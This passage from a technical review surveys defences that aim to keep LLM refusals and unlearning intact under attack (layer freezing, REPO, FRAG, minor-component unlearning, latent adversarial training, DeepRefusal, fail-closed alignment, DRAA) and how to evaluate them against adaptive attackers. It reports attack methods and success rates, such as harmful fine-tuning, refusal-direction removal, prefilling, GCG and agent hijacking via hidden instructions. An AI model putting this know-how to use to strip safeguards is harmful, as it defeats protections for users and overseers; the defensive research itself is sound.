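Lee and colleagues also tested the bands of layers that SPPFT's designers had published for four models. With those bands frozen, the models refused 0% to 19% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Freezing an equally wide band elsewhere worked about as well. This doesn't contradict the original SPPFT results, which concerned milder data, but it removes the reason to think that freezing those particular layers gives special protection against an attack.

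Freezing can still protect a customer whose data is slightly contaminated by accident, though it won't stop an attacker who can add more harmful examples. After fine-tuning on five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests with layers 0 to 17 frozen, compared with 5% or less without freezing. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful and the rest harmless, the model learned its task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. With 15 harmful examples in the mix, refusal fell to 8% to 14%.

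A defender who holds both the original and the tampered weights can try to repair the damage. The change to a weight matrix is itself a matrix, which can be split into patterns ordered by size. Lee and colleagues found that subtracting the two largest patterns from each changed matrix brought refusal back to between 76% and 100% in four models, as long as the attacker had trained briefly and only on the attention matrices. When the attacker also trained Llama's MLPs, the repaired model refused 71% of harmful requests after three passes over the attack data and 34% after eight. An attacker who spread the change evenly over many patterns reduced the repaired model's refusal rate to zero.

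### Distance moved in weight space

The spread-out attack resisted repair even though its total weight change was less than half that of an ordinary attack. How a change is distributed can evidently matter more than its size. Researchers who want unlearning to resist fine-tuning have reached similar conclusions, although they first tried to explain resistance by size, reasoning that the further unlearning moves a model's weights from the original, the further fine-tuning has to move them back.

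Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, use this to explain the results of their method, REPO. REPO trains on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompt. For each token, a small classifier predicts from the activations after the last layer whether the continuation is toxic or harmless, while the model is trained to make the two indistinguishable. A second loss keeps the model's predictions on the harmless text close to the original ones.

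They then fine-tuned the model on ten toxic examples. The table gives average toxicity before and after, on prompts like those in training and on new ones. CB stands for circuit breakers.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium, familiar | GPT-2 Medium, new | Gemma-2B, familiar | Gemma-2B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.116 → 0.169 | 0.206 → 0.294 | 0.083 → 0.108 | 0.215 → 0.257 |
| NPO | 0.143 → 0.202 | 0.230 → 0.377 | 0.247 → 0.255 | 0.439 → 0.461 |
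| DPO | 0.144 → 0.200 | 0.224 → 0.357 | 0.146 → 0.169 | 0.244 → 0.304 |
| CB | 0.120 → 0.438 | 0.332 → 0.678 | 0.160 → 0.161 | 0.412 → 0.402 |
| RMU | 0.215 → 0.253 | 0.363 → 0.463 | 0.206 → 0.329 | 0.356 → 0.579 |

REPO ends with the lowest toxicity in every column, but it already had much of that lead before the attack. On familiar prompts, GPT-2's toxicity rose by 0.053 with REPO, 0.059 with NPO and 0.056 with DPO, so the three methods were about equally durable there. REPO's clearest gain in durability is on new prompts to GPT-2, where toxicity rose by 0.088, compared with 0.147 for NPO and 0.133 for DPO.

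REPO moved the weights further than DPO and NPO did, especially from the middle of the network to the end. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues link this to earlier work that found more resistance in models further from the original. But the three methods also differ in their losses, so comparing them can't establish that distance is the cause of the resistance. The pattern by depth is also nearly the opposite of RepNoise's, where late layers hardly mattered. REPO's tests involved toxicity in small models without safety training, so both results may be right, but they don't give developers a general rule about depth.

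A more basic problem with distance is that adding random noise to every weight also moves a model a long way. The damaged model may score well on a distance measure even though it has lost its abilities along with the unwanted knowledge.

### Alignment with forgotten and retained text

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that what counts is which weights move. Their reasoning starts from how fine-tuning updates a weight. In a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the gradient for one weight is

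∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂y_i) · x_j

where y is the layer's output. If input x_j is zero on all the attacker's data, the gradient is zero and the weight stays where the developer put it. An edit to weights that are active on forgotten text and quiet on everything else should therefore survive fine-tuning on everything else.

They turn this into a score, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), which a developer can compute without running an attack. Each weight gets two measures of importance:

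F_ij = |W_ij| · f_j / r_j and R_ij = |W_ij| · r_j / f_j

Here f_j and r_j are the typical sizes of input j on forgotten and retained text. For a weight of 0.5 whose input averages 4 on forgotten text and 1 on retained text, F is 2 and R is 0.125. With D for the squared weight changes, the score is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

so it is high when the edit falls on weights that matter mainly for the forgotten text.

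Across 30 unlearned models, Chen and colleagues compared the score with how much knowledge came back after fine-tuning on both forgotten and retained text. The rank correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 means that a higher score always goes with less recovery. Without the models made with their own unlearning method, which they built on the same principle, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. Fine-tuning on forgotten text is a hard test for the theory because that text reactivates the quiet inputs. But FRAG mostly separates methods that delete selected weights from methods that adjust all weights a little, and it is much less precise within the second group. Much of the correlation may come from the difference between the two groups.

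Forget-retain pruning sets selected weights to zero. In Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on retained text left accuracy at 41.7%. After RMU, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 47.9% to 55.2%. But pruning also cut the MMLU score sharply, from 78.8% to 66.8%, whereas RMU lowered it by less than one point. Some of pruning's durability may therefore come from general damage to the model.

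### Minor components of the activations

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, study directions in activation space instead of single weights. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions (the dominant components) and only slightly along the many others (the minor components). In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary unlearning changed mainly the dominant components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes in the minor components survived fine-tuning better.

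A simplified analysis of training gives a formula for the share of a change that fine-tuning reverses along component k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that component, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If cT is 3, a component with variance 1 recovers 95% of the way, and one with variance 0.01 recovers 3%. This is close to Chen and colleagues' argument. In both accounts, fine-tuning quickly changes whatever its data uses heavily and is slow to reach the rest.

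Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to work through the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes MLP outputs to right angles with their original values. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant components out of the gradients. The attacker trained on 80% of the forgotten facts, and the test used the other 20%. These are the results for cybersecurity, where the original model scored 57.6%:

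| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU does little by itself, but adding it to CIR lowers accuracy after the attack by another 6 to 7 points. With MLP Breaking, the final model loses less than one point on MMLU. A control experiment supports the explanation. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middle-ranked or random components instead of the dominant ones, accuracy after relearning was about 37%, no lower than with CIR alone.

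The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, may have a related effect. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) update each weight matrix as a whole and give every pattern in its gradient the same size. If one pattern is nine times as strong as another, plain gradient descent moves the weights nine times as far along it, while the spectral update moves them equally far along both. They report that the model then recovers less of what it unlearned under relearning, which is consistent with changes along weaker patterns lasting longer.

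### Layered unlearning

Qian and colleagues change the order of training instead of its location. They suspect that ordinary unlearning adds one shared mechanism, an inhibitor, that suppresses all the forgotten material at once. Fine-tuning on any part of the material then switches the inhibitor off, and the rest comes back too. Layered unlearning tries to create several inhibitors with different coverage. With the material split into parts A, B and C, it has three stages:

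1. Unlearn A while training the model to retain B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while retaining C.
3. Unlearn A, B and C.

The first stage has to produce an inhibitor that affects only A, because the model must still answer questions about B and C. The second stage adds an inhibitor for A and B, and the third adds one for all three. Retraining the model on B should then disable the second and third inhibitors but leave the first in place, so an attacker who does this also regains answers about C, but not about A.

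Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with RMU as the underlying method and hazardous questions split at random into the three parts. The attacker trained either on multiple-choice questions or on raw text about the same subjects:

| Attacker trains on | Test on | RMU, questions | Layered, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
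| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

The barrier works in one direction. Training on later parts recovers less of the earlier ones than with ordinary RMU, and after training on C the model is close to guessing on A. Layering gives later parts no real protection against training on earlier ones, and often makes them slightly easier to recover. Raw text weakens the barrier considerably, raising accuracy on A from 26% to 36% when the attacker trains on C. When Qian and colleagues layered SimNPO, a relative of NPO, the protection was more even between the two directions.

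A developer could put the most dangerous material in part A, where it gets the most protection, but an attacker who already has some of that material can start there and recover the rest. The stages also take more computation and careful tuning, and the number of boundaries the model has to learn grows quickly with the number of parts. Qian and colleagues did not test whether the barrier survives benign fine-tuning on unrelated text.

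## Training refusal to survive damage at many layers

Layered unlearning gives a model several inhibitors, so that if an attacker disables one, the others still work. Some methods apply a similar idea to refusal: they damage the model's internal processing, for example by removing the refusal direction, and train the model to refuse anyway. Models already compensate for some damage through self-repair, but only partly and unpredictably, and these methods are meant to make that compensation reliable.

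### One signal in many layers, or many signals

A model can have spare capacity for refusal in two ways. Several layers may write the same signal, or the model may have several signals, each strong enough to cause refusal by itself. Suppose two toy models refuse if the final residual stream has at least 2 units along any refusal direction. In model A, layers 5, 15 and 25 each add 2 units along the same direction. In model B, layer 15 adds 2 units along each of three perpendicular directions.

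| Damage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 stops writing | 4 units left, refuses | Nothing left, complies |
| One direction removed at every layer | Nothing left, complies | Two signals left, refuses |

Model A has independent layers and model B has independent directions. Neither property implies the other, so an experiment that removes directions provides little evidence about whether layers are independent. Training may also make a model robust only to the particular damage applied during training.

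### Latent adversarial training

In latent adversarial training (LAT), each step first searches for a small change to the activations that stops the model refusing, then updates the weights so that it refuses despite the change. Let f(x) be the activations at the disturbed layer for prompt x, and let g be the rest of the network. In the basic version, training solves

min over θ of max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

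where θ is the weights, δ is the added vector, y is a refusal and L is the loss for producing it. The limit ε keeps the search from simply destroying the activations.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, changed the inner search. Their targeted version looks for the δ that makes a specific harmful reply likely, instead of any δ that makes refusal unlikely. The model then trains on

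L = −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful reply))

with δ in place. If the disturbed model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful reply 0.6, the loss is 1.61 + 0.92 = 2.53. If training moves these to 0.9 and 0.05, the loss falls to 0.16. A second loss, on ordinary conversations without any disturbance, preserves the model's other behaviour.

For Llama-2-7B-chat, they disturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own limit, and only at the tokens of the prompt. They also trained Llama-3-8B. The table gives attack success on it in per cent:

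| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilled reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt, optimised text | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many harmful examples, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The LAT model was also trained on perturbed input embeddings, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing the inner layers. The Llama-2 experiments included embedding training as a separate baseline, and adding LAT improved average robustness further. LAT also required over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, which trains against GCG suffixes. Untargeted LAT did about as well as the targeted version under most attacks, but much worse under prefilling and GCG.

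LAT can make a model answer fewer harmless requests. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, gave a LAT-trained Llama-3-8B 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, and it answered only 60% of them, compared with 98% for the original model. Earlier tests had found smaller side effects, with MMLU falling from 63.8% to 61.3% and the model still answering 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones.

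### Disturbing one layer or several

Sheshadri and colleagues report that disturbing several layers typically worked better than disturbing one. They settled on four evenly spaced layers after trying different choices. They describe this as a heuristic, so it is weak evidence about how much the extra layers help.

In their unlearning experiments, however, which combined LAT with RMU, disturbing the layer just before RMU's target layer worked best. One layer earlier, RMU failed to unlearn unless they made the disturbance smaller. Adding LAT also slowed relearning somewhat. After an attacker trained repeatedly on two hazardous texts, biosecurity accuracy rose to 50.3% with RMU alone and to 43.0% with LAT added.

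Layer-wise adversarial patch training first attacks the model to choose which layers to disturb during training. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random vectors at one layer at a time, scaled to match the activations there. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack produced harmful answers to 41% of requests at the most effective single layer, and to 96% when success at any layer counted. The 96% figure has the same weakness as the layer deletions by Zhao and colleagues, because the attack has 32 chances to succeed on each request.

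They then trained each model for only 20 steps to give its original safe reply while a random vector disturbed a layer where the attack had worked. To limit side effects, they averaged the trained weights with the original ones. They gave the trained weights the largest share, up to half, that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within five points of the original model's.

| Model | Weakest layer | Attack success at that layer | Share of trained weights |
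|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9 → 7 | 60% → 28% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 → 19 | 36% → 13% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 → 14 | 35% → 30% | 0.1 |

After training, a different layer was the weakest in each of these three models and in the three base models that Gu and colleagues also trained. The new weakest layer was always more robust than the old one had been, so training reduced the weakness as well as moving it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved least, probably because nine-tenths of its final weights came from the original. On AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests, attack success against it fell only from 45.5% to 44.5%.

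The tests used random vectors like those in training. Vectors computed from gradients are much more dangerous, raising attack success at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without this training from 41% to 82%. The study also didn't compare fragile layers with layers chosen at random, so it's unclear whether finding the fragile ones first was worth the effort.

### Removing the refusal direction at random

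DeepRefusal replaces the search for a harmful vector with a known one. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, first found a single refusal direction r̂ with the method of Arditi and colleagues. During training, they removed it at randomly chosen places:

h′ = h − QM(h · r̂)r̂

Each layer is selected for removal with probability p, and each token within a selected layer is then selected with the same probability. With p set to 0.5, the removal affects an average of a quarter of all combinations of layer and token, or eight layers per token in a 32-layer model. Some training examples also begin the reply with 20 to 25 harmful tokens, after which the model has to refuse.

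On Llama-3-8B, the training reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 86.8% to 0.4% and of GCG attacks from 24% to 2%. When Xie and colleagues computed a new refusal direction on the trained model and removed it, this attack succeeded on only 0.2% of harmful requests, compared with 92.5% on the original model. But the same attack succeeded 36.9% of the time on the trained Llama-2-7B, and an attack that disguises requests as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B.

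The closest DeepRefusal comes to an experiment on the number of layers is a test of different values of p. The second column is the expected number in a 32-layer model, 32p², and the others are percentages:

| p | Layers disturbed per token | Success when refusal direction is removed | GCG success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.7 | 50 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 79.7 | 34 | 22.0 |
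| 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 | 22 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3.3 | 2 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 2 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 32 | 0.0 | 0 | 49.5 |

(The 3.3% at p = 0.5 differs from the 0.2% in the main results, which gives some idea of the variation between runs.)

Protection against removal appears suddenly between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. When only about three layers lose the direction, the model can presumably pass the training test by writing the same signal again at a later layer. That would make it more like model A, which fails once an attacker removes the direction everywhere. At p = 1, the model can't do this and needs some other signal, but it also refuses half of the harmless prompts. The experiment varies how many layers the training disturbs but not which ones, so it doesn't show whether early or late layers matter more.

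Another variant, which removed each layer's own refusal direction instead of one shared direction, did far worse. Removing the refusal direction from the trained model raised attack success to 77.4%, and GCG reached 68%. This is likely because removing each layer's own direction suppresses refusal less, as it did in the replication on Llama-3.1-8B, so training against it probably teaches the model less.

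### Fail-closed alignment

DeepRefusal removes one direction throughout training, so it doesn't stop the model from relying on a single replacement. Coalson and Hong remove the replacement too, and then its successor. They call the result fail-closed alignment, after safety equipment that defaults to the safe state when part of it breaks. Their method repeats three steps, ten times in the main experiments:

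1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, starting from a difference in means and improving it by optimisation.
2. Add it to the list and, on harmful prompts, remove every direction on the list at all layers and tokens.
3. Train the model to refuse despite the removal, while keeping its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The directions can overlap, so subtracting them one by one would remove some parts twice. The method instead builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix Q, that covers the same space, and computes

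h′ = h − QQᵀh

For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) span the first two coordinates, so removing both directions changes the stream (2, 3, 1) to (0, 0, 1). Any new refusal signal has to use the third coordinate.

Coalson and Hong tested the method on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They used six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, jailbreaks written by people, persuasive rewordings, and FlipAttack, which reverses the order of the words. These are averages over the five models:

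| Training | Attack success | XSTest prompts answered | General accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 92.4% | 63.4% | 6.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 62.8% | 5.8 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 79.6% | 62.9% | 6.3 |

The difference in attack success between fail-closed training and LAT is within the margin of error (p = 0.051). Fail-closed training has a clearer advantage on harmless prompts, though it still raises the models' refusal rate on them by about 13 percentage points. The fail-closed models were also trained on 200 other prompts from XSTest, which may make that result look better than it is. FlipAttack still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, a weakness obscured by the average attack success rate.

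Three of the attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) optimised their prompts directly against each trained model. This is a fairer test than reusing prompts that worked on the original model, but the attacks were not designed specifically to defeat several refusal signals. Coalson and Hong also chose the best of the ten training stages by testing them with the same kinds of attack, except GCG, on other harmful prompts.

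The best evidence that refusal relies on several signals comes from Llama-3-8B. When the researchers removed all ten directions from the trained model at once, attack success rose only from 0% to 1%. They also trained a version with only the newest direction removed at each stage. It too had several directions that could cause refusal when added, but removing them together raised attack success to 97%. So a direction that can cause refusal isn't necessarily a backup.

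Ten rounds of training produced fewer than ten working signals, however. Five of the ten directions, when added to harmless prompts, made the model answer fewer than 80% of them, and three of those made it answer fewer than 10%. The last five directions were nearly inactive on harmful prompts. The first five were active, but every attack examined weakened all of them. PAIR and AutoDAN weakened the first two by 53 to 58% and the next three by 25 to 45%. The signals may therefore share an earlier step, such as recognising that the request is harmful, and an attack on that step could weaken them all.

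### Refusal after neurons are removed

An attacker with the weights can also delete neurons, the individual units of an MLP. In *Moving the Safety Barrier*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep refusing after such deletions. Their method, dynamic routing adaptive alignment (DRAA), first selects neurons that respond more strongly to harmful text than to harmless text. One criterion is that the difference in average activation, divided by the standard deviation, must be above 3. A neuron that averages 5 on harmful text and 2 on harmless text, with a standard deviation of 0.8, scores 3.75 and meets this criterion.

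DRAA then sets the selected neurons to zero and collects prompts that the intact model refuses but the damaged one answers. Each prompt is used to make a training pair for DPO, with the refusal as the preferred reply. During DPO, the selected neurons work normally, but training can't change their weights, so other parts of the model have to learn the preference. Despite the method's name, the finished model has no routing system that switches between paths.

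For the main test, the attacker selected a new set of about 3,700 neurons on each trained model. Li and colleagues also tried kinds of damage that the method hadn't used. The table gives attack success on 313 harmful requests, before and after DRAA:

| Damage | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% → 0.0% | 1.9% → 0.3% |
| Neurons removed, same selection method | 89.1% → 8.3% | 56.2% → 3.8% |
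| Neurons removed, different selection method | 27.8% → 13.7% | 96.8% → 29.7% |
| Gradient-based attack | 76.0% → 46.3% | 97.4% → 48.6% |
| Refusal direction removed | 95.5% → 93.0% | 42.5% → 11.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B can lose thousands of neurons and still refuse, but removing one direction still leaves it almost defenceless. The simplest explanation is that the spare neurons write along the same refusal direction as the ones they replace, as the layers of model A do. The outcome varies by model, and Llama-3.2-3B resists both kinds of damage better.

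A second removal helped to show where the compensation came from. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images, and put the harmful requests inside pictures. They removed the same fixed set of neurons from the original and the trained model, then also removed the neurons whose activity had jumped most in response:

| Neurons removed | Original | DRAA |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 209 of 313 | 81 of 313 |
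| First set and the neurons that compensated | 253 of 313 | 169 of 313 |

The second removal more than doubled the number of successful attacks on the trained model, so the compensating neurons probably help it refuse. A control that removed the same number of other neurons would strengthen this conclusion, since any further damage might weaken refusal. The trained model still resisted nearly half of the requests, but Li and colleagues accept that this doesn't show that the routes are fully independent.

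The fixed set also did much more damage to the trained model than a newly selected one. In the main test on the same task, where the attacker chose neurons on the trained model, only 5 of 313 attacks succeeded, compared with 81 with the fixed set. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the selection method may overlook some important neurons after training. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern with circuit breakers. Their attacks on the trained Llama-3-8B succeeded 1.2% of the time when they removed a direction computed on that model, and 48.0% of the time when they removed the original model's direction.

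### Resistance to damage outside the training

Coalson and Hong compared several methods by removing one refusal direction from each trained Llama-3-8B. They computed the direction afresh on each model, once as a difference in means and once by optimisation. The first two columns of figures are attack success rates:

| Training | Difference in means removed | Optimised direction removed | XSTest prompts answered |
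|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Refusal after harmful openings | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| Disturbed input embeddings | 0.0% | 13.5% | 18% |
| LAT | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Fail-closed | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |

DeepRefusal did much worse here than in its own tests, where the same kind of attack succeeded 0.2% of the time. The two simpler methods resisted removal about as well as fail-closed training, even though neither removes a refusal direction during training. But they also made the model refuse most harmless prompts that sound alarming, so their robustness may come from refusing almost anything suspicious. Only the fail-closed model combined strong resistance with a low rate of over-refusal, so redundant signals are a more plausible explanation for its results. However, its training on other XSTest prompts may have lowered its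 over-refusal rate.

The evidence for independent directions is still incomplete. Removing all ten training directions repeats the damage used in the last round of training. Removing the newly computed directions is less like the training damage, but the researchers removed them only one at a time. An attacker could keep finding new directions in the finished model and remove them together.

Fail-closed training can protect a model against the removal of refusal directions without protecting it against prefilling. The fail-closed Llama-3-8B refused almost every harmful request with all ten directions removed, but prefilling still succeeded 83.5 to 87.5% of the time. DeepRefusal resisted prefilling on Llama-3-8B, but when Xie and colleagues left the harmful openings out of its training, prefilling's success rate rose from 0.4% to 83.7%. In this model, resistance to prefilling seems to come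 from training on such openings. The fail-closed versions of both Gemma-2 models and Qwen2.5-14B resisted prefilling without that training, with success rates at or below 5.5%.

None of these results shows that different layers support refusal independently. Removing a direction everywhere, or neurons across the whole network, can't distinguish a model with many refusal layers from one like model B, in which a single layer writes every signal. A direct test would disable one block of layers at a time in the trained model and check whether the model still refuses harmful prompts and still works on harmless ones.

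## Testing a chosen site against an informed attacker

To compare two sites fairly, a developer has to change only the site, but moving an intervention to another layer often changes other things too. Suppose a circuit breaker has adapters in every layer from layer 0 through its target layer. Training updates the adapters in 21 layers if the target is layer 20, but in only 11 if the target is layer 10. If the deeper target works better, the cause could be its depth or the larger number of trainable weights. Raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 30 in the shallower version would make the number of trainable weights roughly equal, since 21 × 16 is 336 and 11 × 30 is 330.

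### A fair comparison

These steps deal with the most common sources of bias:

1. Use the same model, training data, prompt format and number of trainable parameters at every site.
2. Divide the prompts into three separate sets: one for training, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for the final test.
3. Try several strengths at each site. Keep the strongest one that stays within fixed limits on side effects, such as refusing 5% of harmless prompts and losing one point on MMLU.
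4. Run the same tests on the original model and, for steering, with a random vector of the same length.
5. Attack every site with the same effort, and report over-refusal and capability loss next to attack success.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a steering study with several of these controls. The researchers formatted all prompts identically, tried a range of strengths, and used random vectors to check that refusals came from the chosen direction and not merely from disturbing the model. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, call for separate training and test prompts and for equal attack budgets.

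They also show why a developer shouldn't take the baseline figure from someone else's paper. They ran the suffix attack GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with small differences in prompt format, number precision and token filtering. Attack success ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message. Differences of that size could easily hide the effect of moving an intervention by a few layers.

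### The best of 32 layers

Most published layer sweeps don't meet all of these conditions. Li and colleagues tested every layer at the strength that suited the last layer. Wang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal at each layer. *ASRU* (2026), an unlearning study on models that process images, searched only the intermediate layers and kept the one that produced the most refusals, so it can't show whether an early or late layer would have been better.

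Another common problem is choosing a layer and reporting its result on the same prompts. Suppose the true attack success rate is 10% at all 32 layers of a model, and a developer tests each layer on 100 prompts. The chance that a given layer shows four successes or fewer is about 2.4%. The chance that at least one of the 32 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.024)³² ≈ 54%

On average, the best layer will show about 4% and the worst about 17%. In a plot of this sweep, one layer would look four times as safe as another, although all the layers are equally safe. On new prompts, the best layer would return to about 10%.

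This calculation assumes the 32 tests are independent. Real sweeps usually reuse the same prompts at every layer, which makes the results more alike and the bias smaller. The bias is still worth removing, and a second set of prompts is enough to do it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) chose each model's layer on part of the held-out test set, then ran an evaluation on 24 prompts from that same set. It also reports results on all 487 test prompts, which are more reliable.

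### Zero successes in 100 prompts

An attack that fails on all 100 test prompts may still work on others. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 4.8% when p is 3%. An exact 95% confidence interval for p is 0% to 3.6%, so an attacker with 1,000 harmful requests might get answers to as many as 36 of them.

The usual error bar is misleading when the measured rate is zero. It uses the standard error √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), where p̂ is the measured rate and N is the number of prompts, so it shrinks to zero and suggests complete certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval for small tests. For zero successes in 100 prompts, the upper limits of these intervals are 3.7% and 3.6%.

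### One sample per prompt

Many evaluations collect a single reply to each prompt, built by taking the most probable token at every step. Deployed models usually pick among likely tokens at random, so an attacker can send the same prompt again and get a different reply. If each reply has a 5% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 20 independent samples is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 64%

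This is the highest possible result for an average success rate of 5% per sample, because it assumes that every prompt is equally vulnerable. If half the prompts have a 10% chance of working on each sample and the rest have none, 20 samples succeed on only 44% of prompts. If 5% of prompts always work and the rest never do, 20 samples still succeed on only 5%.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the data they read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that average success over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every task had had a 57% chance each time, nearly all would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so the chance of success must have differed a great deal between tasks.

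Repeated sampling can rival much more elaborate attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, drew 50 highly random replies to each, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, though a different judge scored the replies. Many of the 160 requests weren't really harmful, which inflates both figures, but the comparison shows that a one-sample rate and a best-of-50 rate measure different things. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success by up to 37%.

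### Attacks that know the site

Even a large test is weak evidence for a defence if the attacks aren't adapted to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. The original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

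One of the 12 was circuit breakers. An attacking model that wrote prompts and learned from feedback on them reached a 100% success rate against it on HarmBench. The low success rates for prompt attacks in the original circuit-breaker tests therefore don't hold against an attacker who adapts. In a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while a group of human testers succeeded in all of them.

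Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two tests that developers often confuse. Attacks held out from training show whether a defence generalises, while new attacks designed against the finished defence show whether it has opened other weaknesses. In CAISI's experiment, the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent 11% of the time, but new attacks developed for that agent on one set of tasks succeeded 81% of the time on a different set.

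For a chosen site, the tests can follow the attacker's access:

| The attacker controls | Test that takes the site into account |
|---|---|
| Prompts only | Automated search and human testers who know which layers the defence reads or changes, with many samples per prompt |
| The start of the reply | Harmful openings specific to each request |
| Input embeddings | Optimised vectors, with the search tuned on the defended model |
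| Activations | Removal of directions at the site, after it and at every layer, using directions from both the defended and the original model |
| Weights | Relearning and hostile fine-tuning, both of all layers and of only those outside the site |

An attacker with more access can still use every weaker attack, so the best success rate should never fall from one row to the next. If it does, the stronger attack was probably badly tuned. This happened with circuit breakers on Mistral, where rewritten prompts beat optimised embeddings until outside researchers improved the embedding attack.

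The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state first what the safeguard must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, then to gather several kinds of evidence, involve outside testers and repeat the assessment regularly. A protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence's rules and compares the defended system's usefulness with that of an undefended one. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the researchers used knowledge of how each defence works to attack it, except for one defence, which they identify, where they lacked the resources to do so.

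### JBShield and its replacement

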